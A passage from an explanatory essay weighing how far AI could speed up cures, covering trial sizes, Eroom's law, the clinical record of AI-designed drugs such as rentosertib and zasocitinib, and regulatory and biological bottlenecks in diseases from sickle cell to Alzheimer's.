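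n = 7.85 × 0.09 / 0.01 ≈ 70 patients per group.

The approximation is rough when one group has no events, and an exact calculation gives closer to 80. With either figure, the trial of the cure is more than five times smaller.

If the larger trial takes 16 months to enrol its 860 patients, the smaller one could enrol its 140 in under three months at the same pace. Both trials then have to follow the last patient for a year, so the total time falls from 28 months to about 15. A better drug wouldn't shorten the trial further, because this one already prevents every heart attack.

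Researchers could shorten the follow-up by recruiting more people. Only about 0.83% of the control group would have a heart attack in a single month, but a trial with about 930 patients in each group could detect a complete cure in that time if the drug worked immediately. This would be strong evidence that the drug prevents heart attacks for a month. Doctors would still not know whether it keeps working for a year, or whether patients would stay protected after they stopped taking it.

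A small trial can also miss a dangerous side effect. Suppose the drug causes fatal liver damage in one patient in 1,000. If 70 patients take it, the chance of seeing even one case is only 7%. For a 95% chance, about 3,000 people have to take it. Doctors might accept that uncertainty for a cancer that kills most patients within a year, but they would be less willing to accept it for a pill meant for millions of fairly healthy people.

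### The fastest vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines show how short the process can get. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was published, so designing it instantly would have saved only two days.

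The rest of the process was also fast. The vaccines from BioNTech/Pfizer and Janssen took eight months of clinical development, compared with a median of 7.3 years for the infectious-disease medicines in *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*. That is 11 times faster, and it happened without a superintelligence. These vaccines are evidence against the argument that AI can't cure diseases quickly because drugs take ten years.

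Money and political will partly explain why Covid-19 vaccines were tested so quickly. Governments paid in advance, so companies could build factories and overlap the stages of testing before they knew whether a vaccine worked. Regulators examined data as they came in and accepted a typical follow-up of about two months before authorising emergency use. Volunteers were easy to find. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* credits the speed to flexible regulation, trial plans agreed in advance and an unusual alignment of investment, and says the willingness to work this way faded with the emergency. Governments could recreate much of this for other diseases, with or without AI.

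The biology was also favourable, which no government can arrange. Scientists had worked for years on related coronaviruses and on vaccines made from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. They already knew which viral protein to target. A vaccine produces an immune response within weeks, and infected people usually develop symptoms within days. The virus was spreading so widely that a trial with more than 40,000 participants could record enough cases in a few months to test the vaccine. In the BioNTech/Pfizer trial, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group.

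Alzheimer's has almost none of these advantages. Researchers still disagree about what to target, patients decline over years, and a drug that reaches the brain may get there after much of the damage is done. A rare disease may have fewer patients worldwide than the BioNTech/Pfizer trial had participants. The vaccines also prevented disease in healthy people, whereas a cure has to reverse a disease that has already started.

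Authorising the vaccines quickly also meant learning about some risks later. Doctors recognised a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder linked to the Janssen vaccine only after millions of people had received it. The speed was still worth it, because many more people would have died during a longer wait. The same reasoning could justify approving treatments for other deadly diseases faster, but late side effects that a longer trial might have caught would then emerge only after approval.

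### Eroom's law

Long before modern AI, drug researchers got much better tools and still produced fewer drugs for their money. The OECD's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* gives one estimate of 40 new drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and 0.7 in the early 2000s. Meanwhile, reading DNA, screening compounds and modelling molecules on computers became far cheaper.

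Jack Scannell, a British investment analyst, and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law about the growing power of computer chips. They found that drugs per billion dollars had halved roughly every nine years and proposed four causes, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises:

- New drugs have to beat old ones that are good and cheap. The analysts compare this to writing pop songs when every song has to be better than the Beatles and all the Beatles' records are free.
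- Regulators demand more evidence after each scandal, as they did after thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.
- Companies respond to competition by adding people and money, whether or not this produces more drugs.
- Researchers overestimate how far basic biology and mass screening improve a molecule's chances in patients.

The first cause is partly a sign of success. Companies have little reason to look for another antibiotic when a cheap one already cures an infection, so they work on harder diseases and get fewer drugs for their money. Drugs per dollar fell because spending rose while the FDA kept approving about 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010. So Eroom's law isn't evidence that cures were slowing down, and it is weak evidence of how long any one of them took.

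The OECD essay gives more weight to the models researchers use to decide which drugs to test in people, such as infected mice or tumour cells in a dish. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks drugs in the same order as tests in patients would. Animal models of bacterial infection did this well, which helped companies find good antibiotics, but models of Alzheimer's and advanced solid cancers do it badly. If a drug's effect in mice doesn't predict its effect in people, the drug that works best in mice is no more likely to help patients than one picked at random, however many drugs researchers test.

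By some measures, the decline has stopped since 2010. Annual approvals roughly doubled, partly because genetics helped researchers match drugs to small groups of patients with a known fault, for whom good models are easier to find. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases* that the FDA's main drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 drugs were for rare diseases. Each new drug now tends to have fewer eligible patients, so twice as many approvals doesn't necessarily mean twice the benefit.

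Deloitte estimates that the average cost for large companies to bring a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Their estimated return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes drugs. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analysed the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, also found that productivity had stabilised somewhat but had not lastingly recovered, mainly because so many drugs still fail late in development.

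This history is a good reason to doubt that an AI would produce many more cures just by finding candidates faster. Decades of cheaper searching haven't made drugs cheaper to develop. According to the OECD essay, AI will probably help only modestly in the near term, because the data on poorly treated diseases are too unreliable to train it well. That argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which could design better experiments and use the results to build disease models that predict what happens in patients. That would improve the step that has held drug research back, but the superintelligence would first have to test the models against real patients.

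## What AI has delivered in medicine so far

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). That could change in early 2027, when the FDA is due to decide on a psoriasis pill that some people call AI-designed. A phase 3 trial began in September 2026 for a lung drug whose target an AI system had picked.

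The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so every count of AI-discovered drugs depends on the definition used. In some cases, software picked the protein to attack and designed the molecule, while in others it only helped chemists sort through candidates. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) quotes estimates ranging from 117 to more than 173 for the number of these drugs that have reached human trials.

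### Better in phase 1, ordinary in phase 2

In a 2024 study for the Boston Consulting Group, Jayatunga and colleagues were the first to analyze how these drugs fare in trials. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review about kidney disease, reports that this count was broad and included vaccines, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had discovered. Only 24 of the 75 had phase 1 results, and only ten had phase 2 results.

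| Trial | Succeeded | Success rate | 95% range, given the small numbers | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 69–96% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | About 40% (Norstella: 28%) |

Luck probably doesn't explain the phase 1 result. If the true pass rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about once in 75 tries. The phase 2 result is much weaker evidence. If each of the ten drugs had Norstella's 28% chance of success, four or more would succeed about 30% of the time, so the result is consistent with both no improvement and a doubled success rate.

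The choice of projects could explain the phase 1 result even if AI did not improve drug design. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI-derived drugs target well-understood biology with familiar chemistry. Such drugs are less likely to be toxic or behave unexpectedly in the body. A company that made equally cautious choices without AI might do nearly as well.

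These results run only to the end of 2023. At a 2026 cancer conference, researchers presented a newer count of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2, but these numbers don't update the success rates, because a drug can complete a trial and still fail it. The researchers must also have used a different definition from Jayatunga's, since Jayatunga already had ten phase 2 results more than two years earlier. The best recent check is IQVIA's finding for small companies, which matches Jayatunga's pattern.

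Even an improvement confined to phase 1 would be valuable. Of every 1,000 drugs that enter trials, about 67 now reach the market. If 87.5% passed phase 1 instead of 47% and Norstella's other pass rates stayed the same, the number would be

1,000 × 0.875 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 124.

That is nearly twice as many, if the drugs that pass phase 1 only because of AI succeed in later stages as often as the rest. It would be a real gain in the rate of cures, though far less than tenfold, and no single drug would arrive sooner.

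### Why good molecules fail

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials fit their locks well and fail because they open the wrong one, as Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* explains.

Phase 1 trials mostly test whether a molecule is safe, how much of it reaches the blood and how long it stays there, all of which depend on the molecule's own properties. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether acting on the molecule's biological target treats the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this difference to explain why AI's advantage disappears between the two phases.

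AI probably improved at chemistry first because chemistry gives faster feedback. A chemist can make a molecule, measure how tightly it binds within days or weeks, and add the result to a large stock of earlier measurements. Someone who thinks a certain protein drives Alzheimer's may wait years for results from patients to show whether that is right, and few such guesses have had a clear test. An AI therefore has far more data to learn from about molecules than about which proteins drugs should target.

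Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The drug, VRG50635, missed its main goal for efficacy in an early trial. Verge had expected blood levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein that leaks from damaged nerve cells, to fall in patients who took it, but they rose. Another company, BenevolentAI, tested BEN-2293, a skin treatment for eczema, on 91 adults for 28 days. The drug was safe but didn't do enough for either itching or inflammation, and the company cut 180 jobs.

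Early signs of benefit can also fade. Recursion, one of the largest AI drug companies, tested REC-994 in patients with clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. The clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo. But Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 because, according to ProMarket, the sign of efficacy "failed to hold".

ProMarket goes too far when it also claims that AI has "largely conquered" the problem of bad molecules. In August 2025 Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs with physics simulations and machine learning, stopped developing a cancer drug after the treatment killed two patients in phase 1.

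Speeding up early research doesn't help if the drug is later abandoned. In January 2020, DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. Its makers abandoned the drug two years later, after phase 1.

AI can also look for new uses for existing drugs. Recursion's software suggested that REC-4881, a drug it had licensed from the Japanese company Takeda, might help people with an inherited condition that fills the bowel with hundreds or thousands of precancerous growths. According to PharmaVoice, the drug reduced patients' overall burden of growths by a median of 43% over about three months, in a condition with no existing drug treatment. The trial continues into 2027. Because reusing a drug skips most of the chemistry,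 it tests whether AI can pick targets more directly than designing another new molecule would.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most important case so far, because AI supplied both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. About five million people have it, and half of them die within three or four years.

Insilico's software first analysed data on genes, proteins and other molecules from patients' tissue and picked out TNIK, an enzyme that seemed to drive the scarring. Other programs then designed molecules to block TNIK. They included a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first gets better at generating plausible ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded the system for molecules with useful properties.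 *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that getting from target to finished molecule took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years.

Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial and so isn't a neutral judge, said nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. If he is right, Insilico's AI chose a new target, which is the step that has held the other drugs back.

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals took one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after the deepest possible breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on placebo. *Redefining drug discovery* notes that the benefit grew with the dose, as one would expect if the drug caused it. Existing drugs only slow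 the loss of lung capacity, so a rise would be a notable advance.

The trial was too small to establish that the drug works. With 71 patients in four groups, each average comes from about 18 people, and a few unusual patients can shift it a lot. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that progresses over years. The researchers designed the trial mainly to test safety. REC-994 had also looked promising at the same stage.

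The Phase 3 trial should settle the question. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the 52-week trial began in September 2026, and its main endpoint is how quickly patients lose lung capacity. This is a surrogate for what patients care about, which is breathing comfortably and living longer, but the researchers will also record how long each patient goes before the disease gets worse.

Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions", which means between September 2029 and September 2030. Since the main results aren't due until October 2029, 2030 looks more likely. Rentosertib first entered human trials in 2021, so the clinical part would take about nine years. Adding the 18 months of discovery gives 10.5 years in all. With a conventional discovery period of 4.5 years, the total would have been 13.5 years, so the speed-up is

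13.5 / 10.5 ≈ 1.3.

Insilico cut the time for discovery by about two-thirds and for the whole process by less than a quarter. In 2025, the German company Boehringer Ingelheim won approval for Jascayd, another drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. It was the first new treatment for the disease in more than a decade, and one analyst called its likely impact "modest".

Rentosertib also shows how old the AI behind today's clinical results is. Insilico chose TNIK and designed the molecule before the first human trial in 2021, and so before ChatGPT existed. Drugs designed with the models of 2026 won't have phase 3 results until the 2030s. Current success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a much more capable AI would choose targets. The timeline is more informative, because those nine years of human testing wouldn't have been any shorter if a superintelligence had designed the same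 molecule in an afternoon. To shorten them, it would have had to find a better drug or a better way to test it.

### Zasocitinib, and what counts as AI

Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill awaiting the FDA's decision, is further along than rentosertib and has much stronger evidence. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger's software, and Takeda bought it in 2022 for $4 billion upfront. Two phase 3 trials enrolled a total of 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

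Whether zasocitinib would be the first approved AI drug depends on the definition of "AI drug". BioSpace called it AI-designed in the headline *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Schrödinger's software combines physics simulations of how molecules interact with machine learning, and drug companies used such tools for years before ChatGPT. Ramy Farid, who runs Schrödinger, said people hadn't heard about the drug's origins "because we weren't calling it AI". It seems fair to say that software, including some machine learning, helped design zasocitinib, but that no AI system discovered it the way Insilico's discovered rentosertib.

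Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug matters less than what it targets. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, as does Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill already on the market. Nimbus knew TYK2 was the right target and needed a better molecule to block it. It seems to have made one, because in a direct comparison more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu.

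Generate:Biomedicines is taking a similar approach to severe asthma with GB-0895, an antibody it engineered with AI. Phase 3 trials began in December 2025 and should enrol about 1,600 patients. An approved asthma drug already acts on the same target. The start date also casts doubt on Insilico's claim that rentosertib is the first drug from generative AI to reach phase 3, although Insilico can reply that only its drug had a target chosen by AI.

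Better drugs for known targets can help millions of people, but they mostly improve on existing treatments. Zasocitinib, for example, is a daily pill that controls psoriasis but doesn't cure it. Companies also tend to choose the same targets. Bruce Booth, an investor in computational drug discovery, counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse. Another drug for one of those targets won't help treat a disease that has no known target.

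### What AlphaFold solved

Before AlphaFold could predict protein shapes, researchers often spent months or years on experiments to work out a single one. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most pills. A chemist can use it to see where a possible drug might attach to its target before making the drug.

A chemist who knows where a molecule fits still doesn't know how tightly it will bind, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains. A drug that binds weakly may need a dose too large to be safe. The chemist also has to find out whether the body absorbs the molecule, whether the liver destroys it and whether it attaches to other proteins and causes harm. AlphaFold doesn't provide this information or identify which protein to target.

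Isomorphic Labs, Demis Hassabis's company, is trying to solve more of these problems. In February 2026 it reported that its new system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drugs fit unfamiliar proteins, and that it could estimate binding strength better than physics simulations could. Nobody outside the company had replicated these results by August 2026, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. If they hold up, chemists will waste less time making molecules that don't work, though they will still have to choose the target.

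Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November. The November round took its total to more than $7.7 billion and its estimated value to $50 billion, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). By the end of November, the company had not given a drug to any patients. Hassabis had predicted human trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026, and Isomorphic said only that it was "gearing up for clinical trials".

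Five years without a human trial isn't slow for a new drug company, though it looks slow beside Hassabis's hope of designing a drug in months or weeks. In the conference study of 117 drugs, AI companies took a median of 6.5 years from founding to first phase 1 trial. Isomorphic spent part of its five years building its tools, so its second drug could come much faster than its first. Its $50 billion valuation reflects what investors hope will happen in patients, and there is no clinical evidence yet to compare it with.

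### The enzymes that Claude found

Drugs from the language models of 2026 haven't had time to reach late-stage trials, so the evidence of what those models can do in biology comes from the laboratory. The best-known example is from Anthropic, which set up a biology laboratory in the spring of 2026. On 23 September, it announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026).

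The scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents that plan and carry out their own tasks, searched for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months to do this. One agent noticed a series of short, repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to the gene for an odd reverse transcriptase and the gene for an unknown protein.

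The arrangement resembles CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as a strange pattern of repeats. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments, and early results suggest that the new system might be programmable like CRISPR. Nobody knows what the system does in nature. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei called the finding "preliminary" but suggested that it might be a new way to edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who wasn't involved in the work, called the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing".

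Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he had already found the same thing. He had just finished a doctorate for which he used Claude extensively, and his group had spent four years studying the system. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him calling the two results "essentially the same finding" and not just work on related proteins. His group had shared its unpublished research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denied that its discovery came from his work.

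The timing doesn't prove that information leaked from Mestre's conversations into Anthropic's search. Several groups often approach the same discovery at once, and Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system. Settling this would require an outsider to check whether Anthropic trained the model on those conversations and what the agents could look up during the search. If Claude had seen the answer, the case is poor evidence that AI can make discoveries. Otherwise, Claude did a long search very quickly and recognised something unusual in the results, which is a useful scientific skill.

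Even on Anthropic's account, Claude's finding differs from the CRISPR example that Amodei's prediction relies on. He thinks smarter researchers could have seen the potential of CRISPR decades before anyone did. Human researchers had already reached Claude's finding or were close to it, so Claude probably brought it forward by a few years at most. Turning it into medicine would take longer. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen places, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023.

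## Which diseases could be cured faster, and how

The CRISPR treatment that regulators approved in 2023 is for sickle cell disease, an inherited illness in which misshapen red blood cells block small vessels and cause severe pain. Biologists have known its cause since 1956, when Vernon Ingram found a single wrong building block in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. For decades this knowledge did little for patients. Bone marrow transplants began to cure a few in the 1980s, but most had no matching donor.

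Researchers lacked a way to act on the cause of sickle cell disease. In 2008 geneticists found that a gene called BCL11A helps switch off the fetal form of haemoglobin after birth. The fetal form works well, so switching it back on would make up for the faulty adult form, and from 2012 CRISPR gave researchers a way to do that. Doctors remove cells from the patient's bone marrow, edit them and put them back, as Science-Based Medicine explains. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The wait for this treatment lasted 67 years, and human trials took up about five of them.

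An effective cure for hepatitis C, a viral infection that slowly destroys the liver, took 24 years to develop. Scientists identified the virus in 1989, but they couldn't get its genes to copy themselves reliably in laboratory cells until 1999, so for ten years they had no good way to screen drugs. Early treatment with interferon cured only a small minority of patients and made many feel dreadful. Chemists first made sofosbuvir in 2007, the FDA approved it in December 2013, and combinations that include it now cure more than 95% of patients in two or three months.

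Trials took up only a small part of the wait for each cure, which supports Amodei's view that smarter researchers could bring cures forward by decades. The case is clearer for sickle cell disease, where the cure had to wait for CRISPR, than for hepatitis C. Several laboratories tried for years to grow the hepatitis C virus and failed, and an AI would have had to run many of those experiments too. Both diseases also had a single identifiable cause, which many diseases that are still incurable lack.

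### What stands in the way

Some diseases are incurable because nobody can get a treatment to the right cells. Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them by their thirties, comes from faults in a single gene, which scientists found in the 1980s. A treatment has to reach muscles all over the body, including the heart, and the healthy gene is too big for the viruses that usually carry genes into cells. The liver is much easier to reach because it naturally takes up fatty particles from the blood. The brain is harder to reach, although The Jackson Laboratory's *What is gene editing* describes how researchers corrected mutations directly in the brains of mice in 2025. Delivery is an engineering problem that a superintelligence should be good at, since researchers can check within weeks whether an edit reached the right cells.

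In other diseases the target evolves. Suppose one cancer cell in 100 million carries a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. A patient whose cancer has spread may have 100 billion cancer cells, or about 100 grams, so the expected number of resistant cells before the first dose is

10¹¹ × 10⁻⁸ = 1,000.

The drug kills the rest, and the tumour grows back from those thousand. If doctors give two drugs at once, and a cell needs a separate one-in-100-million mutation to survive each of them, the expected number is

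10¹¹ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 0.00001.

Only about one patient in 100,000 would then start treatment with a cell that resists both drugs. Combination chemotherapy already cures most men with metastatic testicular cancer. In many other cancers, a single mutation can make a cell resistant to both drugs, or the combination is too toxic. An AI that could find the right combination for each tumour would help a great deal, though doctors would still have to wait to see whether the cancer returned.

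Three-drug combinations have kept HIV from evolving resistance since 1996, but they don't cure it. The virus inserts its genes into the DNA of resting immune cells, where the drugs don't affect it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the number of these cells halves only about every 44 months during treatment. At that rate, going from a million cells to one would take about 73 years. A cure would have to remove the hidden virus, and proving that it had done so would take a long time. A child in Mississippi whom doctors hoped they had cured went 27 months without treatment before the virus came back.

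Most cases of Alzheimer's disease have no single known cause that a drug could remove. Lecanemab, an antibody that clears clumps of the protein amyloid from the brain, slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months in its main trial. That suggests amyloid plays some part, but patients still got worse. Cancer doesn't have a single cause either. *Asharq Al-Awsat*, a London-based Arabic newspaper, describes it as a family of diseases that differ in their mutations, tissues and response to treatment.

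Stopping Alzheimer's at an advanced stage would still leave a person badly disabled, because the neurons are already dead. There is more hope of replacing dead neurons in Parkinson's disease. In two small trials published in 2025, surgeons implanted laboratory-grown cells that make dopamine, the chemical Parkinson's patients lack, and the cells survived for at least 18 months. Restoring lost memories would be much harder, because memories depend on how particular neurons were connected. If those connections are gone and nobody recorded them, new neurons won't contain the information. A superintelligence might restore someone's ability to form new memories but be unable to recover the old ones.

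Finally, companies may abandon a useful drug because they can't make money from it. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats the physician Emilia Javorsky's argument that new antibiotics are bound to be unprofitable because doctors hold them back to prevent resistance. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic against resistant infections in 2018 and went bankrupt ten months later. Marcus also mentions tanespimycin, a cancer drug whose maker dropped it partly because its patent was running out. He treats it as a drug that worked, but no regulator ever approved it, so the antibiotic is the better example. Britain has adopted a political solution that needed no new science: it pays a fixed yearly fee for some antibiotics, however few doses doctors use.

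### A treatment made for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. His liver lacked a working enzyme for clearing the ammonia the body makes when it breaks down protein. Ammonia damages the brain, and about half of babies with the disease die in early infancy. Within six months, doctors and scientists had designed, made and tested a gene-editing treatment for his particular mutation.

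They used a base editor, a relative of CRISPR that changes a single DNA letter without cutting through both strands. Fatty particles delivered to KJ's liver the instructions for making the editor and a short guide RNA that led it to the faulty letter. According to Superinteressante's *Bebê com doença incurável recebe primeira terapia pessoal de edição de genes* (2025), the treatment targeted one of his two copies of the gene, and the FDA took only a week to allow it. The team had already tested the editor in mice, where it edited 42% of liver cells.

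KJ received three infusions between February and April 2025. A year after the first infusion, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reported that he was walking and talking, could eat more protein and needed less medication. His doctor, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, said that "this treatment isn't a cure", although the host of Harvard Gazette's *The healing power of gene therapy* (2026) called him "healed". Nobody knows how many of his cells carry the correction, because doctors avoided the risk of taking a liver sample. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* rightly treats the case as one patient's experience, which can't show how well the method works in general.

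Still, six months is very fast, and the team did it without a superintelligence. Sequencing had identified the cause, the liver was easy to reach, and blood tests could show within days whether KJ was coping better with ammonia. He was likely to die or suffer brain damage without treatment, which justified a large risk. The team also relied on years of earlier work on the editor and the particles, so only the guide RNA and the exact choice of editor had to be new. Few diseases meet all these conditions, but patients with those that do could benefit quickly.

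The same researchers have since tried to make the method easier to repeat. *New FDA Plausible Mechanism Framework Spurs Development of Personalized In Vivo Prime* (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 2026) describes their two-part system for seven related liver disorders. A virus delivers the guide RNAs, and two weeks later fatty particles deliver a prime editor, which can rewrite short stretches of DNA. In preclinical studies, this corrected 30 to 40% of the faulty copies in the liver, and researchers think about 10% would be enough to help patients. The team has discussed with the FDA a single trial covering all seven genes. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) has also won a five-year award of up to $38.9 million for this kind of work from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research.

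### Approval based on mechanism

A company would never recover its costs if it had to run a full set of trials for every mutation. In a 2024 speech, Peter Marks, who then led the FDA's centre for gene therapies, joked that developers couldn't make "three billion visits to the FDA a year", one for each letter of the genome. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* (2026) traces the agency's latest proposals to that speech.

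The FDA published its first draft in February 2026. Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies* explains that developers would have to identify the cause of the disease, show that their treatment acts on it and confirm that the edit took place. They could compare patients with records of how the disease progresses in untreated people instead of with a placebo group. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said a disease with 100 mutations in one gene "will no longer require 100 clinical trials". But the draft doesn't lower the legal standard. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) notes that companies would still need substantial evidence that a treatment works.

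FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a second draft released in October, goes further. Once a company has clinical evidence for one version of a gene editor, it could add versions for other mutations under the same licence, usually with laboratory data alone. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) notes that the FDA would still expect clinical data wherever laboratory results don't reliably predict what happens in patients. Someone with a rarer mutation might wait only months for treatment, although the first patients might wait years for the original trial. The draft is non-binding, and the FDA took comments on it until 27 November.

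A good precedent is the FDA's 2017 decision to approve the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor for 23 more mutations based on tests in laboratory cells. Researchers already knew from patients how well those tests predicted the drug's benefit.

But knowing a disease's mechanism doesn't guarantee a successful treatment. For Duchenne, Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys gives muscles a shortened version of the missing gene. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 because patients' muscles made the shortened protein. A later trial missed its main goal for movement, and in 2025 two teenage patients died of liver failure after treatment. A well-designed treatment can also come too late. In 2018 the Harvard neurologist Timothy Yu gave a girl with a fatal brain disease a drug he had designed for her mutation in about a year. She had fewer seizures, but the disease had already done much of its damage,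 and she died in 2021.

Money may hold these treatments back more than the rules do. Most of the companies that helped KJ worked for free, and the sickle cell treatment, which suits far more patients, costs £1,651,000 per person in England. EveryONE Medicines, which planned to make custom RNA drugs, closed in March 2026. BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* (2026) reports that an anonymous source blamed the February draft, which would require a separate application for each drug. The October draft fixes part of that problem for gene editing but doesn't cover drugs like EveryONE's. In Fierce Biotech's *Genetic medicine luminaries launch new center for personalized therapies*, the director of a new centre for custom epilepsy treatments says that getting insurers to pay is key to its long-term survival.

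Approval based on mechanism also can't help with the most common incurable diseases. According to JD Supra's *FDA Leadership Outlines “Plausible Mechanism” Pathway for Bespoke Therapies*, the FDA's leaders excluded diseases defined by "dozens of unclear genomewide associations", meaning many genes that each seem to raise the risk slightly. That describes most Alzheimer's and much heart disease. If a superintelligence worked out what causes these diseases, some might qualify.

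### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. Hepatitis C has an excellent one. If a blood test finds no virus 12 weeks after treatment ends, the patient is almost always cured, so researchers didn't have to wait decades to count cases of liver failure. Without that test, nobody could have proved by 2013 that sofosbuvir worked.

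Surrogates can also mislead badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats often came before sudden death. Researchers later ran a large trial of two of these drugs. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo (63 of 755, compared with 26 of 743).

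More recent evidence is mixed. Harvard researchers looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, mostly because tumours shrank. All had been on the market for more than five years, but later trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 43% of those uses. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, had failed to slow early Alzheimer's in two trials with about 3,800 patients. The drug had improved some biological markers of the disease, so an AI that relied on those markers would have wrongly counted it as progress.

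Better surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival, could save several years per drug. AI could help find them because it is good at spotting patterns, but researchers would still have to check each one against real outcomes. In 2024, a panel of FDA advisers voted 12 to 0 to accept a sensitive test for leftover cancer cells as a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They could do so because researchers had followed thousands of patients for years in earlier trials.

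### Faster trials

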